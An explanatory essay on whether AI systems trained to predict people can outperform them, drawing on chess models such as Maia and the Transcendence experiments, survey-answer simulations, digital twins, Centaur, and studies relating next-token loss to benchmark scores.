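Functionalists and defenders of the biological view would disagree about whether the simulated physicist feels anything, even if they agreed about everything she said and every step of the computation. Searle came to treat this question about consciousness as part of the question about understanding, and by 2010 he was describing the Chinese room as an argument about consciousness as well as meaning. Someone who separates the two questions can hold that the predictor understands physics but feels nothing.

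## Can a predictor trained on people outperform them?

If a perfect predictor of the physicist samples its answers, it makes the same mistakes she does, and as often. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) asks whether AI that learns by imitation is therefore limited to human performance, or whether we should expect it to do better.

Learning from many people doesn't remove the ceiling by itself. Suppose k people face the same questions and contribute equally to the training data. A perfect predictor of the data gives each answer the average of the k people's probabilities. If R₁ is the first person's average score, R₂ the second's and so on, a system that samples from those probabilities has an average score of

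(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k.

A system that learns equally from several people's answers, and samples its own answers from the probabilities it predicts, gets the average of their scores. If three people are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the system is right 60% of the time. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that this average can't be higher than the best person's score. To beat the best person under these conditions, the system has to do something with its probabilities other than sample from them.

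### Choosing the most probable answer

Suppose 40% of people answer a question correctly and three wrong answers get 20% each. A system that samples its answers in these proportions is right 40% of the time. If it always gives the most common answer instead, it is right every time on that question, even though most people get it wrong.

A setting called temperature moves a system gradually from one method to the other. At temperature T, the system raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 gives ordinary sampling. In this example, the correct answer's probability rises from 40% to 57% at a temperature of 0.5, 84% at 0.25 and 99.7% at 0.1.

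Choosing the most probable answer lowers accuracy when that answer is a misconception. If 40% of people give the same wrong answer and only 20% give the right one, a predictor that samples from the distribution of answers is right 20% of the time, while one that chooses the most probable answer is never right.

A predictor can also outperform a single person. Zhang and colleagues prove that a system that always chooses the most probable answer can beat an expert who knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random, because the random errors are never the most probable answer. A system that replaced the physicist and used this method would leave out her occasional slips in arithmetic. But if she usually uses the wrong formula for some problem, the system would use it every time. It would also differ from her in other ways, such as accepting every invitation when she accepts 70%.

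Language models usually apply the method one token at a time, which can miss the most probable answer. Suppose 60% of people begin their answer with "A" and then split evenly between three endings, while 40% begin with "B" and all finish the same way. The most common complete answer begins with "B", but a system that always picks the most probable next token begins with "A".

### Pooling independent judges

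If five judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 68%.

If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If the judges all learned from the same faulty textbook and make the same errors, the majority is right only 60% of the time, however many judges there are.

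A perfect predictor's probabilities are the shares of people who would give each answer, so choosing its most probable answer has the same effect as taking a very large vote. The system can therefore be right even when every individual is wrong more often than right. Suppose two chess players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time. Otherwise, one moves her queen to a bad square and the other loses a knight. A predictor trained equally on both assigns a 40% probability to the best move and 30% to each blunder. If it always chose its most probable move, it would play the best move every time, although each player's most frequent move is a blunder.

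### Chess players rated below 1000

Zhang and colleagues tested this on games from Lichess, an online chess site. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the text of game records one character at a time, without giving them a board or the rules. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, and two others on games by players rated up to 1300 and 1500. They then measured each model's rating in 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, set to three levels of strength.

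The researchers tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most probable move, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the model capped at 1000. Even a player rated 1450 would be expected to score about 93% against a player rated 1000 under the usual rating formula. The models beat their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

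To see where the improvement came from, the researchers analysed 100 games by the model with the cap of 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%, and raised the estimated chance of winning an average of 2.15 percentage points, with much larger gains in a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways.

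A game made up entirely of common good moves can be very rare. A player with a 95% chance of avoiding a serious mistake on each move has only a 13% chance of getting through 40 moves without one. A system that always plays the majority's move could avoid serious mistakes in almost every game if the majority is right each time. But every move it plays is one that many people would play in that position. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts couldn't.

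The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 didn't play above that rating. The researchers suggest that its training data wasn't diverse enough, because a player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 doesn't play like a 2000 who makes them. In positions that came up more than 100 times, they found that players' moves varied least in the data with the highest rating cap.

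This evidence is thin. It compares only three datasets and mostly covers openings and endgames, because positions in the middle of a game rarely repeat. Variety is an imperfect measure of independence, since stronger players may vary less because they make fewer errors. The other two models also stopped at about 1500, so perhaps a network of this size can't get much further without the board position as input, whatever data it is trained on.

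### Combining what different people know

The proof about sampling assumes that everyone is equally likely to answer every question. In practice, lawyers write more about law and cryptographers more about codes. Suppose a lawyer is right 90% of the time about law and 30% of the time about codes, and a cryptographer is the reverse. On an equal mix of questions, each averages 60%. If each writes only about their own subject, a system that predicts their writing and samples from its predictions is right 90% of the time on both subjects, without changing the temperature.

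Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection. They distinguish it from skill denoising, in which people's errors cancel out, and skill generalisation, in which a system combines facts known to different people. They tested all three with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world.

In the denoising test, 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. After further training on what they wrote, the language model GPT-2 answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most probable token. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. Choosing the most probable token helped because everyone who knew a fact gave the same answer, while the wrong answers differed from expert to expert.

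In the selection test, experts wrote mostly about subjects they knew. With enough experts, the model was almost always right even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Accuracy fell when the experts wrote more about subjects they didn't know.

Generalisation was much harder. Suppose one expert knows only which company Anna works for, and another knows only which city that company is in. A model trained on their writing would have to connect the two facts to say which city Anna's employer is in. In Abreu and colleagues' test, a model with one billion parameters got 34% of such questions right, against 20% for simple guessing rules. It got over 60% right when it wrote out the intermediate step, such as the name of the company. The training data included 80,000 questions of the same form that individual experts could answer, so the model had seen how to combine facts, though not these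 particular facts.

A correct answer of this kind is new in that nobody in the data could have given it. But the data already contained all the facts it relies on, and Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

### Asking for someone better

In his 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever proposed another way to surpass human performance. Developers could ask a sufficiently capable model, "What would a person with great insight, wisdom, and capability do?" Perhaps no such person exists, but he thought there was a good chance the model could work out how they would behave. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said the data of regular people. He argued that a model that had learned how people's thoughts and characteristics lead to their behaviour could combine them in new ways, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

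A system can predict every real person perfectly and still be wrong about an imagined person who is more able than any of them. Suppose people at four levels of ability solve 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of a set of problems. For a fifth level that nobody has reached, one system might continue the straight line and predict 100%. Another might assume that progress slows down and predict 90%, and a third might treat anyone above the fourth level as belonging to it and predict 80%. All three can predict everyone who exists perfectly and so have the same log loss, which means we can't use it to determine which of them extrapolates correctly. Even a system that correctly predicts a success rate of 90% may be unable to produce the solutions.

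The wording of the request is also a problem. Characters of great insight appear mostly in novels, and a perfect predictor of text would continue a passage about one as its real author would. It would therefore give us an ordinary novelist's idea of a genius, with the limits Vinge faced when he tried to write about one. Sutskever's proposal needs a system that takes the request as a description of a person and extrapolates to what that person would say, which may differ from the most accurate prediction of real text.

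Asking a predictor to imitate a better player does work within the range of real players. Maia-2, a transformer that predicts human chess moves, takes a player's rating as part of its input. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. They used probes to look in its internal activity for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the input rating.

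They then retrained only the model's final layer, which turns this internal activity into moves. At ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Like Yudkowsky's actress, who can play someone's errors without sharing them, the model predicting a weak player had information that its predicted moves didn't reflect. But Maia-2 learned from strong players as well as weak ones, and the retraining taught it to make moves it already chose at its highest rating, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can outperform the best players it learned from.

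A request for a better player can also have no effect. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a chess model to follow descriptions of a playing style. An early version was rated 1828 with no request and between 1765 and 1836 with eight requests for strong play. Requests for weak play made no difference either. The games used to teach the model to follow descriptions all came from players rated at least 2200, so they didn't link words about ability to differences in ability. This model was small and specialised, and one trained on a wide range of writing about good and bad reasoning might do better.

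Extrapolation has worked in at least one case. Zhang and colleagues cite Decision Transformer, a model that learns to predict actions from recorded attempts at a task, each labelled with a score for how well it went. When users asked for a higher score than any in the training data, the model could achieve it. A system might do this by joining the good first half of one attempt to the good second half of another, in which case success depends on the task and the recordings. Wisdom also has no numerical score that a user could set higher than any in the training data.

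### Aiming at a score

The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that an imitator isn't generally meant to outperform its expert, because its aim is to reproduce what the expert does. Systems that far outperform people usually have a different aim, such as winning a game or finding a proof that passes a check.

The simplest way to add such an aim is to sample many answers and keep one that passes. Suppose the physicist has a 5% chance of solving a certain problem in a day. A perfect predictor could draw 100 separate attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

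1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

A system that predicts a person can attempt a problem many times as she would. If a computer can recognise a correct solution, the system can solve the problem almost every time without predicting her any better. The post *Just Imitate Humans?* points out that imitations of people could think much faster than people do and run in very many copies, so 100 days of her work might take minutes. But extra attempts don't help if she has no chance of finding the solution.

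Search in chess is more systematic. A program examines its possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own next moves, then chooses the move that leads to the best position it can force. It can use a predictor of human moves to decide which moves to examine first, but still choose a different one. Badanin notes that engines with search remain far stronger than any model without it. He also cites a transformer that reached a Lichess rating of 2895 without searching, but it was trained to predict the move evaluations of Stockfish, a program that plays better than any human.

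Reinforcement learning uses the score to change the system itself. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines this with imitation because the people who demonstrate a task often don't do it optimally. Imitation gives the system a reasonable starting point, so that it succeeds sometimes and can learn from those successes. This start isn't always necessary. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself.

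The score then determines what "better" means. If it comes from checking proofs, the system is rewarded for any correct proof, even one that no human would have thought of. If it comes from people's ratings, the system can learn to give answers that people recognise as better than their own, but also wrong answers that they find convincing.

Training a system to score well can make it worse at predicting people, just as correcting the physicist's mistakes would. In the example where 40% of people answer correctly, suppose reinforcement learning raises the system's probability for the right answer to 95% and splits the remaining 5% equally among the three wrong ones. The system now answers far better than people do, but its average log loss on their answers rises from the entropy floor of 1.92 bits to 3.57. Eli records a similar argument about Shuusaku, a famous nineteenth-century Go player,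 that it is harder to build a program whose play a scholar couldn't tell from his than to build one that beats him.

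## How well do machines predict people today?

Chess provides some of the best measurements of how well machines predict people, because websites record millions of moves along with the exact position each player faced. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) used games from Lichess to measure how often a program picks the move that a human played. Its nine test sets each contain 10,000 games from a different rating band between 1100 and 1900. They exclude moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock and each player's first five moves, since many players memorise openings. About 500,000 positions remained in each set.

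Stockfish matched the human move 33% to 41% of the time, depending on how far ahead it could search. Limiting its search makes it weaker but doesn't make it play like a weak human. Of the Stockfish versions, the one that searched furthest predicted players best at almost every level, including players it would easily beat. Leela, which learned by playing against itself as AlphaZero did, reached 46% at best. One version of Leela matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

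The researchers then trained a network of Leela's type on human games and called it Maia. It has nine versions, each trained on 12 million games from one rating band. Leela can go from random moves to superhuman play in that many games against itself. Maia's versions correctly predicted 50.8% to 52.9% of moves by the players they predicted best, who were usually at or just above the level of the players in their training data. Letting Maia look ahead before choosing a move lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, although much of chess programs' strength comes from looking ahead.

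A perfect predictor of a chess player would play as well as that player, whether the player is Stockfish or an amateur. But when two programs predict imperfectly, we can't infer which one plays better from which one predicts people better. Stockfish, for example, plays far better than Maia but is worse at predicting amateurs.

### From a rating to a person

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine versions with a single model for all levels, trained on 169 million games. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) claims a 25% improvement over the original Maia. If that is a relative gain, it would raise a 52% accuracy to 65%.

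Thousands of people share a rating and often play different moves in the same position, so a model given only the rating can't predict close to 100% of their moves. Individual players do have recognisable habits, and *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reports that programs can identify players from their moves alone. But a model fitted to one player needs about 5,000 of that player's games before it predicts their moves better than a general model does. At 40 moves per game, that is 200,000 decisions, and few people leave such a detailed record of anything else they do.

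Newer methods aim to use less data from each player by starting from what players have in common. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) first finds which known players a newcomer resembles, then adjusts the model using the newcomer's own moves. *Amadeus* (2026) models eight players. One of its two methods keeps the general model fixed and gives each player a list of 128 numbers, which replaces the input that normally represents the player's rating. Such a model's predictions about one player therefore rely heavily on other players' games.

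### Sounding like Daniel Dennett

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 fine-tuned on the works of Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions. For each question, they took four of the model's answers, without choosing the best ones, and asked 425 people to pick Dennett's answer from the five.

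The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. On two of the questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so a current model might well do better.

If the model had been a perfect predictor, its answers would have had the same distribution as Dennett's, and the experts could not have done better than 20% on average. They scored 51%, so the model was not a perfect predictor. Even a score of 20% would not have shown perfect prediction, because the experts were judging which answer seemed most like Dennett's, and a model could write answers that seem like his without predicting what he would actually say.

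A model could write a witty paragraph in Dennett's style, using his favourite terms, and still contradict his views. For example, Dennett held that we can say a chess computer has beliefs if this helps us predict its moves, but the model could argue that we can't. To test prediction, the researchers would have had to check whether the model's answer to each question agreed with Dennett's, or measure the probability it gave to his actual words.

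### Predicting survey answers

Survey answers are easier to score because people choose from a fixed list. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then completed several surveys twice, two weeks apart, including the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes and circumstances.

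To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model information about that person and asked it to answer as the person would. They removed the answers it had to predict, along with 27 survey questions that were too similar to questions in the interview. They first used GPT-4o and later repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. The newer results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey were:

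| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Always giving the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude with demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Claude with the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Another model with the same information, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
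| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The 2024 version of the study became known for a figure of 85%, which is easy to misread. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, it means that the simulations were 85% as accurate as people's own answers two weeks later. It doesn't mean that they got 85% of the answers right. By the same measure, Claude with the interview and surveys scores 72.8/79.5 ≈ 92%. But always giving the most common answer, which uses no information about the person, already scores 59.3/79.5 ≈ 75%. It is more informative to ask how far the simulation gets from the most common answer towards the person's own consistency:

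(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 67%.

Some of these predictions took little insight. The interviews contained direct answers to about one question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

The participants also played five economic games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with someone else. The interview and surveys didn't improve Claude's predictions of these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 with only demographic details. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, while people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that people's accounts of their values may not reveal how they act when money is at stake.

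After designing the study and collecting the data, three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people. They have not released the interviews, for privacy reasons, which makes the results harder for others to check.

### Is self-consistency a ceiling?

A person's own inconsistency limits how well any system can predict them. If someone gives different answers to the same question two weeks apart, a single prediction can't match both. The entropy floor is the exact form of this limit, but measuring it would mean putting the same person in the same situation many times, with no memory of the earlier occasions. A practical substitute is to ask the person the same question twice.

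However, the rate at which people repeat their answers is only a rough guide to the ceiling on prediction accuracy. Two independent answers from the person who accepts 70% of her invitations agree 58% of the time, but a predictor that always guesses "yes" is right 70% of the time.

The 79.5% agreement in the survey study is therefore consistent with different ceilings on accuracy. Suppose all the questions were yes-or-no questions. If people gave their usual answer to each one 88.4% of the time, their two sets of answers would agree 79.5% of the time (0.884² + 0.116²), but a perfect predictor would always guess the usual answer and be right 88.4% of the time. If people were instead completely consistent on 59% of the questions and tossed a coin for the other 41%, their answers would also agree 79.5% of the time, but no predictor could be right more often than that. A model that scores 75.2%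 could thus be about 4 or about 13 points below the ceiling.

People who remember their first answers may repeat them, which makes them look more predictable than they are. Someone who changes her mind during the two weeks looks less predictable, even if a good predictor could have got both answers right.

### Digital twins

A digital twin here is a language model that answers in place of a particular person, based on extensive information about them. An earlier project made twins of more than 2,000 Americans from their answers to over 500 questions, and reported an accuracy of 88% relative to how consistent people's own answers were. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a particular article.

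The researchers scored each twin by how close its answer was to the person's. If the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin scored 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. The same model scored 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts. The difference between 0.746 and 0.748 could be due to chance, so the hundreds of other answers added almost nothing to accuracy.

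They did help the twins tell people apart. The average correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers was 0.20, compared with 0.145 for models that had only demographic facts. Peng and colleagues give an example of how correlation can improve while accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people rate their feeling of lacking control as 2 and 4 out of 7. Predictions of 3 and 3 are each wrong by one point, and so are predictions of 3 and 5, but only the second pair shows who feels less in control. But a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

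The twins' mistakes followed patterns. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On questions with objectively correct answers, they tended to answer correctly even when the people they were imitating didn't know the answer. They also reproduced the default effect (people's tendency to keep whatever option applies if they do nothing) in a famous published experiment but not in a newly designed one. This suggests that the model was partly reproducing published findings about how people behave.

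The twins did much worse than Park and colleagues' simulations seem to do, for several possible reasons. The General Social Survey asks about subjects such as politics, religion and family, which people had discussed in their interviews, while many of the new studies involved unfamiliar situations. The models also differed, although Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and got no better results overall than with GPT-4.1.

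The studies also measured accuracy differently. Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people for each question, while the original interview study calculated them across questions for each person. It is easier to score well on the second measure. If nearly everyone supports one policy and opposes another, a system that predicts the average answer to each question will correlate well with most individuals, even though it predicts the same answers for everyone.

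In their newer analysis, Park and colleagues tested whether each simulation reflected its particular person or just gave generic answers. When a simulation was given the interview and surveys, its answers matched its own person's on 73% of questions and a generic simulation's on 64%. When it was given only demographic details, its answers matched the generic simulation's more often than the person's.

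### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to predict people's choices in many psychology experiments with one model, Centaur. They fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The preprint, *Centaur* (2024), reports that the model predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment.

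Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* puts the accuracy of the AI model Centaur at up to 64%. That figure is hard to interpret because chance accuracy is 50% with two options but much lower with ten. Log loss is more informative. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports a log loss of 0.51 on a task in which people repeatedly choose between options whose chances of reward keep changing. This is about 0.74 bits (0.51/ln 2), compared with 1 bit for a coin toss between two options. The paper counts a loss of zero as perfect prediction, but if people's choices vary by chance, even the best possible predictor would have a loss above zero, so nobody knows how much of the 0.74 bits is avoidable.

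*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2026) tested whether Centaur needs information about the task people are doing. In one of the four experiments, participants had to learn which kinds of tree grow best in two gardens, pressing I to plant a tree and J to reject it. Liu and Ding removed the instructions from Centaur's input, replaced them with a false instruction to answer J every time, or removed everything except the sequence of keys the participant had pressed.

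Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models in all four experiments without instructions or with the false one. With only the keys, it did so in two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns and doesn't truly understand the instructions. For example, some people tend to repeat their last response and others to alternate, and a model can use this without being told that the choices concern trees.

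Centaur did best with the real instructions, so it made some use of them. Ignoring the false instruction was also reasonable for a predictor, because the participants had never seen it, and once the record showed someone pressing I, a perfect predictor would no longer expect J every time. But the experiment undermines the common inference that Centaur's beating the specialised models is evidence that it understands the instructions, because it can beat those models without seeing the instructions.

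In these tests, Centaur also sees the person's real choices so far, an advantage it would lose if it took the person's place and had to continue from its own choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it both ways on three tasks and found that it predicted well, but that the behaviour it generated differed systematically from people's. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more favourable, saying that data from models like Centaur are often difficult to distinguish from human behaviour. The results may depend on the task, since *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* describes one on which Centaur, acting alone, reproduced the range of strategies that people use.

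Centaur sometimes behaves in ways that are clearly not human. A perfect predictor of people would forget as many digits as they do, but Science (2025) reported critics' complaints that Centaur can recall far too many and respond with superhuman reaction times.

Pirolli (2025) objects in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur is a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Better predictions alone wouldn't answer this objection, because it is about how the model predicts people's choices.

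### What an average leaves out

Suppose people ask the physicist 1,000 questions in a year, and only ten of them require her knowledge of physics. One system correctly predicts 750 of her routine answers but none of her physics answers. Another predicts 735 routine answers and all ten physics answers. The first is more accurate, 75% to 74.5%, but only the second could do her job. Similarly, a missing minus sign barely changes an average over words.

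The chess results suggest that little of a model's average accuracy may depend on ability. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1900 should score about 99% against a player rated 1100. Yet the versions of Maia trained on players at these two ratings predicted the same move in 65% of positions. All the versions were more accurate when one move was much better than the rest, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that such moves are often obvious, like recapturing a piece. The versions tended to be less accurate when the human had played a bad move.

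Most survey questions have no right answer, so predicting people's responses to them is little evidence of ability. On questions that do have right answers, machines have often predicted people badly because they were too able. The twins, for example, gave facts that their humans didn't know, and Stockfish finds moves that an amateur would miss. Greater ability doesn't help a system predict someone unless the system can also identify the limits of that person's ability.

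A test can give rare responses more weight by including more of them. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg did this for chess blunders, defined as moves that reduce a player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder and tested it on nine million blunders and nine million other moves. A program that never predicted a blunder would be right most of the time in ordinary games but would score 50% on this test.

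## What does the argument show about language models?

Good prediction is not enough for intelligence, because the small language models of 2022 were better than people at predicting text but were not more intelligent. Some people nevertheless infer that language models must be intelligent because they learn to predict what people write, which takes intelligence, while others infer that they can't be because all they do is predict the next token.

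### People against models

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 people play a version of Shannon's guessing game. Each player guessed a random passage of web text one token at a time, seeing the correct token after each guess. The players were right on 29% of their 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same dataset. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which is less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3, beat every player.

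The players' scores are far below the 69% that Shannon's subject achieved, but they had to choose from about 50,000 tokens rather than his 27 characters. Practice didn't help much. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

The game put people at some disadvantage because they don't normally divide text into tokens. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. They couldn't tell how much of the change came from removing awkward fragments and how much from removing rare names, which models predict better than people do.

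The researchers also tried to estimate people's log loss. No one can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens. Instead, 54 people compared two tokens at a time, one of which had really come next, and said how likely each was to be the real one. Such comparisons are enough to recover a probability. If a player thinks "cat" is twice as likely as "dog" and four times as likely as "fish", and nothing else is possible, she gives "cat" a probability of

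1 / (1 + ½ + ¼) = 4/7 ≈ 57%.

The researchers used a sample of comparisons to estimate the same sum for the whole vocabulary. People again did worse than a small model, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. This result is less certain than the first because players could choose from only 11 probabilities between 1% and 99%, and some found the scoring confusing. Someone who predicts text well can also be bad at assigning probabilities to their predictions.

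An earlier comparison had rated people better than GPT-3 at predicting text, with a loss of about 3.6 bits per word against 4.4. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to a study that had asked people how human various sentences looked and then extended a curve fitted to much weaker models. Branwen's estimate that people were well ahead of the models of 2020 therefore also looks doubtful, at least for web text.

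Yet people wrote more coherent text than GPT-2, and in 2022 models were still generally considered worse than people at answering questions and writing code. Writing and predicting are different tasks. Someone who has written "She put the milk back in the" can simply add "fridge". A predictor has to assign the right probabilities to "fridge", "refrigerator", "carton" and thousands of other tokens, and knowing how many websites are American helps it do this. Small gains on nearly every token can outweigh failures on the few that require reasoning. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* adds that the models may have predicted better than people partly because they store more general knowledge than any person, and that a system can do so and still plan badly.

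None of this contradicts the argument about perfect predictors. The models in the game predicted strangers better than people did, but still far from perfectly. The physicist would probably also get about 30% of the tokens right on random web pages, and we could learn nothing about her physics from that score. Mahoney's claim is harder to defend, because he held that predicting text as well as a human does amounts to solving artificial intelligence.

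### Compression and test scores

Prediction is a much better guide to ability when we compare language models with each other. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 31 models on 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) covering general knowledge, programming and mathematics. They also measured each model's log loss per character on recent web pages, program code and mathematics papers. This loss determines how far the model can compress the text.

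Models with lower loss scored higher, and the relationship was close to a straight line. The correlation between loss and average score was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 in each of the three areas, where −1 would be a perfect line. One could predict a model's average score from its loss alone, with a typical error of about 3 percentage points.

The correlation doesn't show that every change that lowers the loss will raise the scores. Developers who use more computing power and better data tend to improve both, which would produce a correlation even if neither affected the other. The line also can't be extended to people, because the results of the guessing game would then imply that people do worse on exams than GPT-2.

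Huang and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They tested only base models and only short contexts, of up to 1,900 tokens. The correlation was much weaker when the text and the test covered different subjects, such as web pages and mathematics. They also left three Qwen models out of the calculation for mathematics because these models had probably seen some of the benchmark problems in training. These models scored higher than expected from their loss, so their loss may have been a better measure of their ability than their scores.

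Later studies found a less tidy relationship. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the programming test with newer models and found no clear correlation. Some models were losing marks for trivial reasons. On one benchmark, 136 of StarCoder2-3B's answers were empty, but only one was empty after brief training on how to format answers. When the researchers gave all the models this training and added more languages and tasks, they again found a close relationship, but between loss and the logarithm of the score. This means that equal reductions in loss multiply the score by the same factor. If one reduction raises the score from 20 to 30, another of the same size raises it to 45, whereas a straight-line relationship would give 40.

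The correlation between loss and benchmark score nearly disappears among models that differ in how they divide text into tokens. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) examined 85 versions of one network trained on the same documents, each with a different tokenizer, the program that divides the text. The correlation ranged from +0.02 to −0.30 across four benchmarks. The strongest correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores.

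They explain how a model's loss on multiple-choice questions can fall without its score improving. Part of the loss on a correct answer depends on how likely the model is to give any of the listed options, rather than write something else. Another part depends on how the model divides that probability among the options, and only this part affects the score. Suppose a model gives the four options a total probability of 1/1,000, with a quarter of that on the right option and half on a wrong one. Its loss on the right answer is about 12 bits. If the total doubles to 1/500, the loss falls by 1 bit, but the model still picks the wrong option. If those two options swap shares instead, the loss also falls by 1 bit, but the model now picks the right option.

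These 85 models were all similar in ability, and their scores varied only slightly more than scores from repeated runs of the same model would. Huang and colleagues compared models that differed far more. Both results can be right if large differences in loss usually come with large differences in ability, but small ones often don't. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that, among small models, lower loss went with better accuracy on average, but the model with the lowest loss wasn't always the most accurate.

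### "Just a next-token predictor"

The blogger Scott Alexander argues against the opposite inference in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), saying that people who dismiss language models as mere next-token predictors confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains by favouring whatever helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. But someone solving an equation isn't thinking about reproduction, and nobody concludes from our evolutionary history that people can't really do mathematics.

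Alexander thinks prediction in the brain is an even closer parallel. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. On his admittedly simplified account, a child learns addition partly because addition is the only way to predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Once she has learned it, she adds the numbers and carries the one without feeling that she is predicting anything.

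In the same way, training on next-token prediction rewards a network for whatever internal method gives good predictions, and that method could be addition. The word "predictor" describes what the training selects for, so finding out which method the network has learned requires examining its internals.

### How a model decides where a line ends

Alexander's example is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studies line breaks in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many documents, such as old emails and program code, have lines of limited width. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to compute whether the next word will fit. A person can see this at a glance, but a model receives only a list of numbers that stand for tokens.

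Suppose the line limit is 50 characters and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the next token should be a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters. To get both cases right, the model has to work out the limit from earlier lines, count the characters in the current one, and predict the next word and its length.

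The researchers found internal activity corresponding to each of these steps. The model represents the character count as a position along a twisting curve in a six-dimensional space. A single straight line would make neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart, and a separate dimension for each of 150 counts would take up too much room. Other parts of the network rotate this curve against a similar one for the line width to estimate how many characters are left on the line. The model then compares that estimate with the length of the next word.

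To check that the model uses the count, the researchers replaced the activity for 42 characters with the typical activity for other counts. This changed whether the model predicted a line break. When they deleted the six dimensions, predictions became much worse where a line break came next and hardly changed elsewhere.

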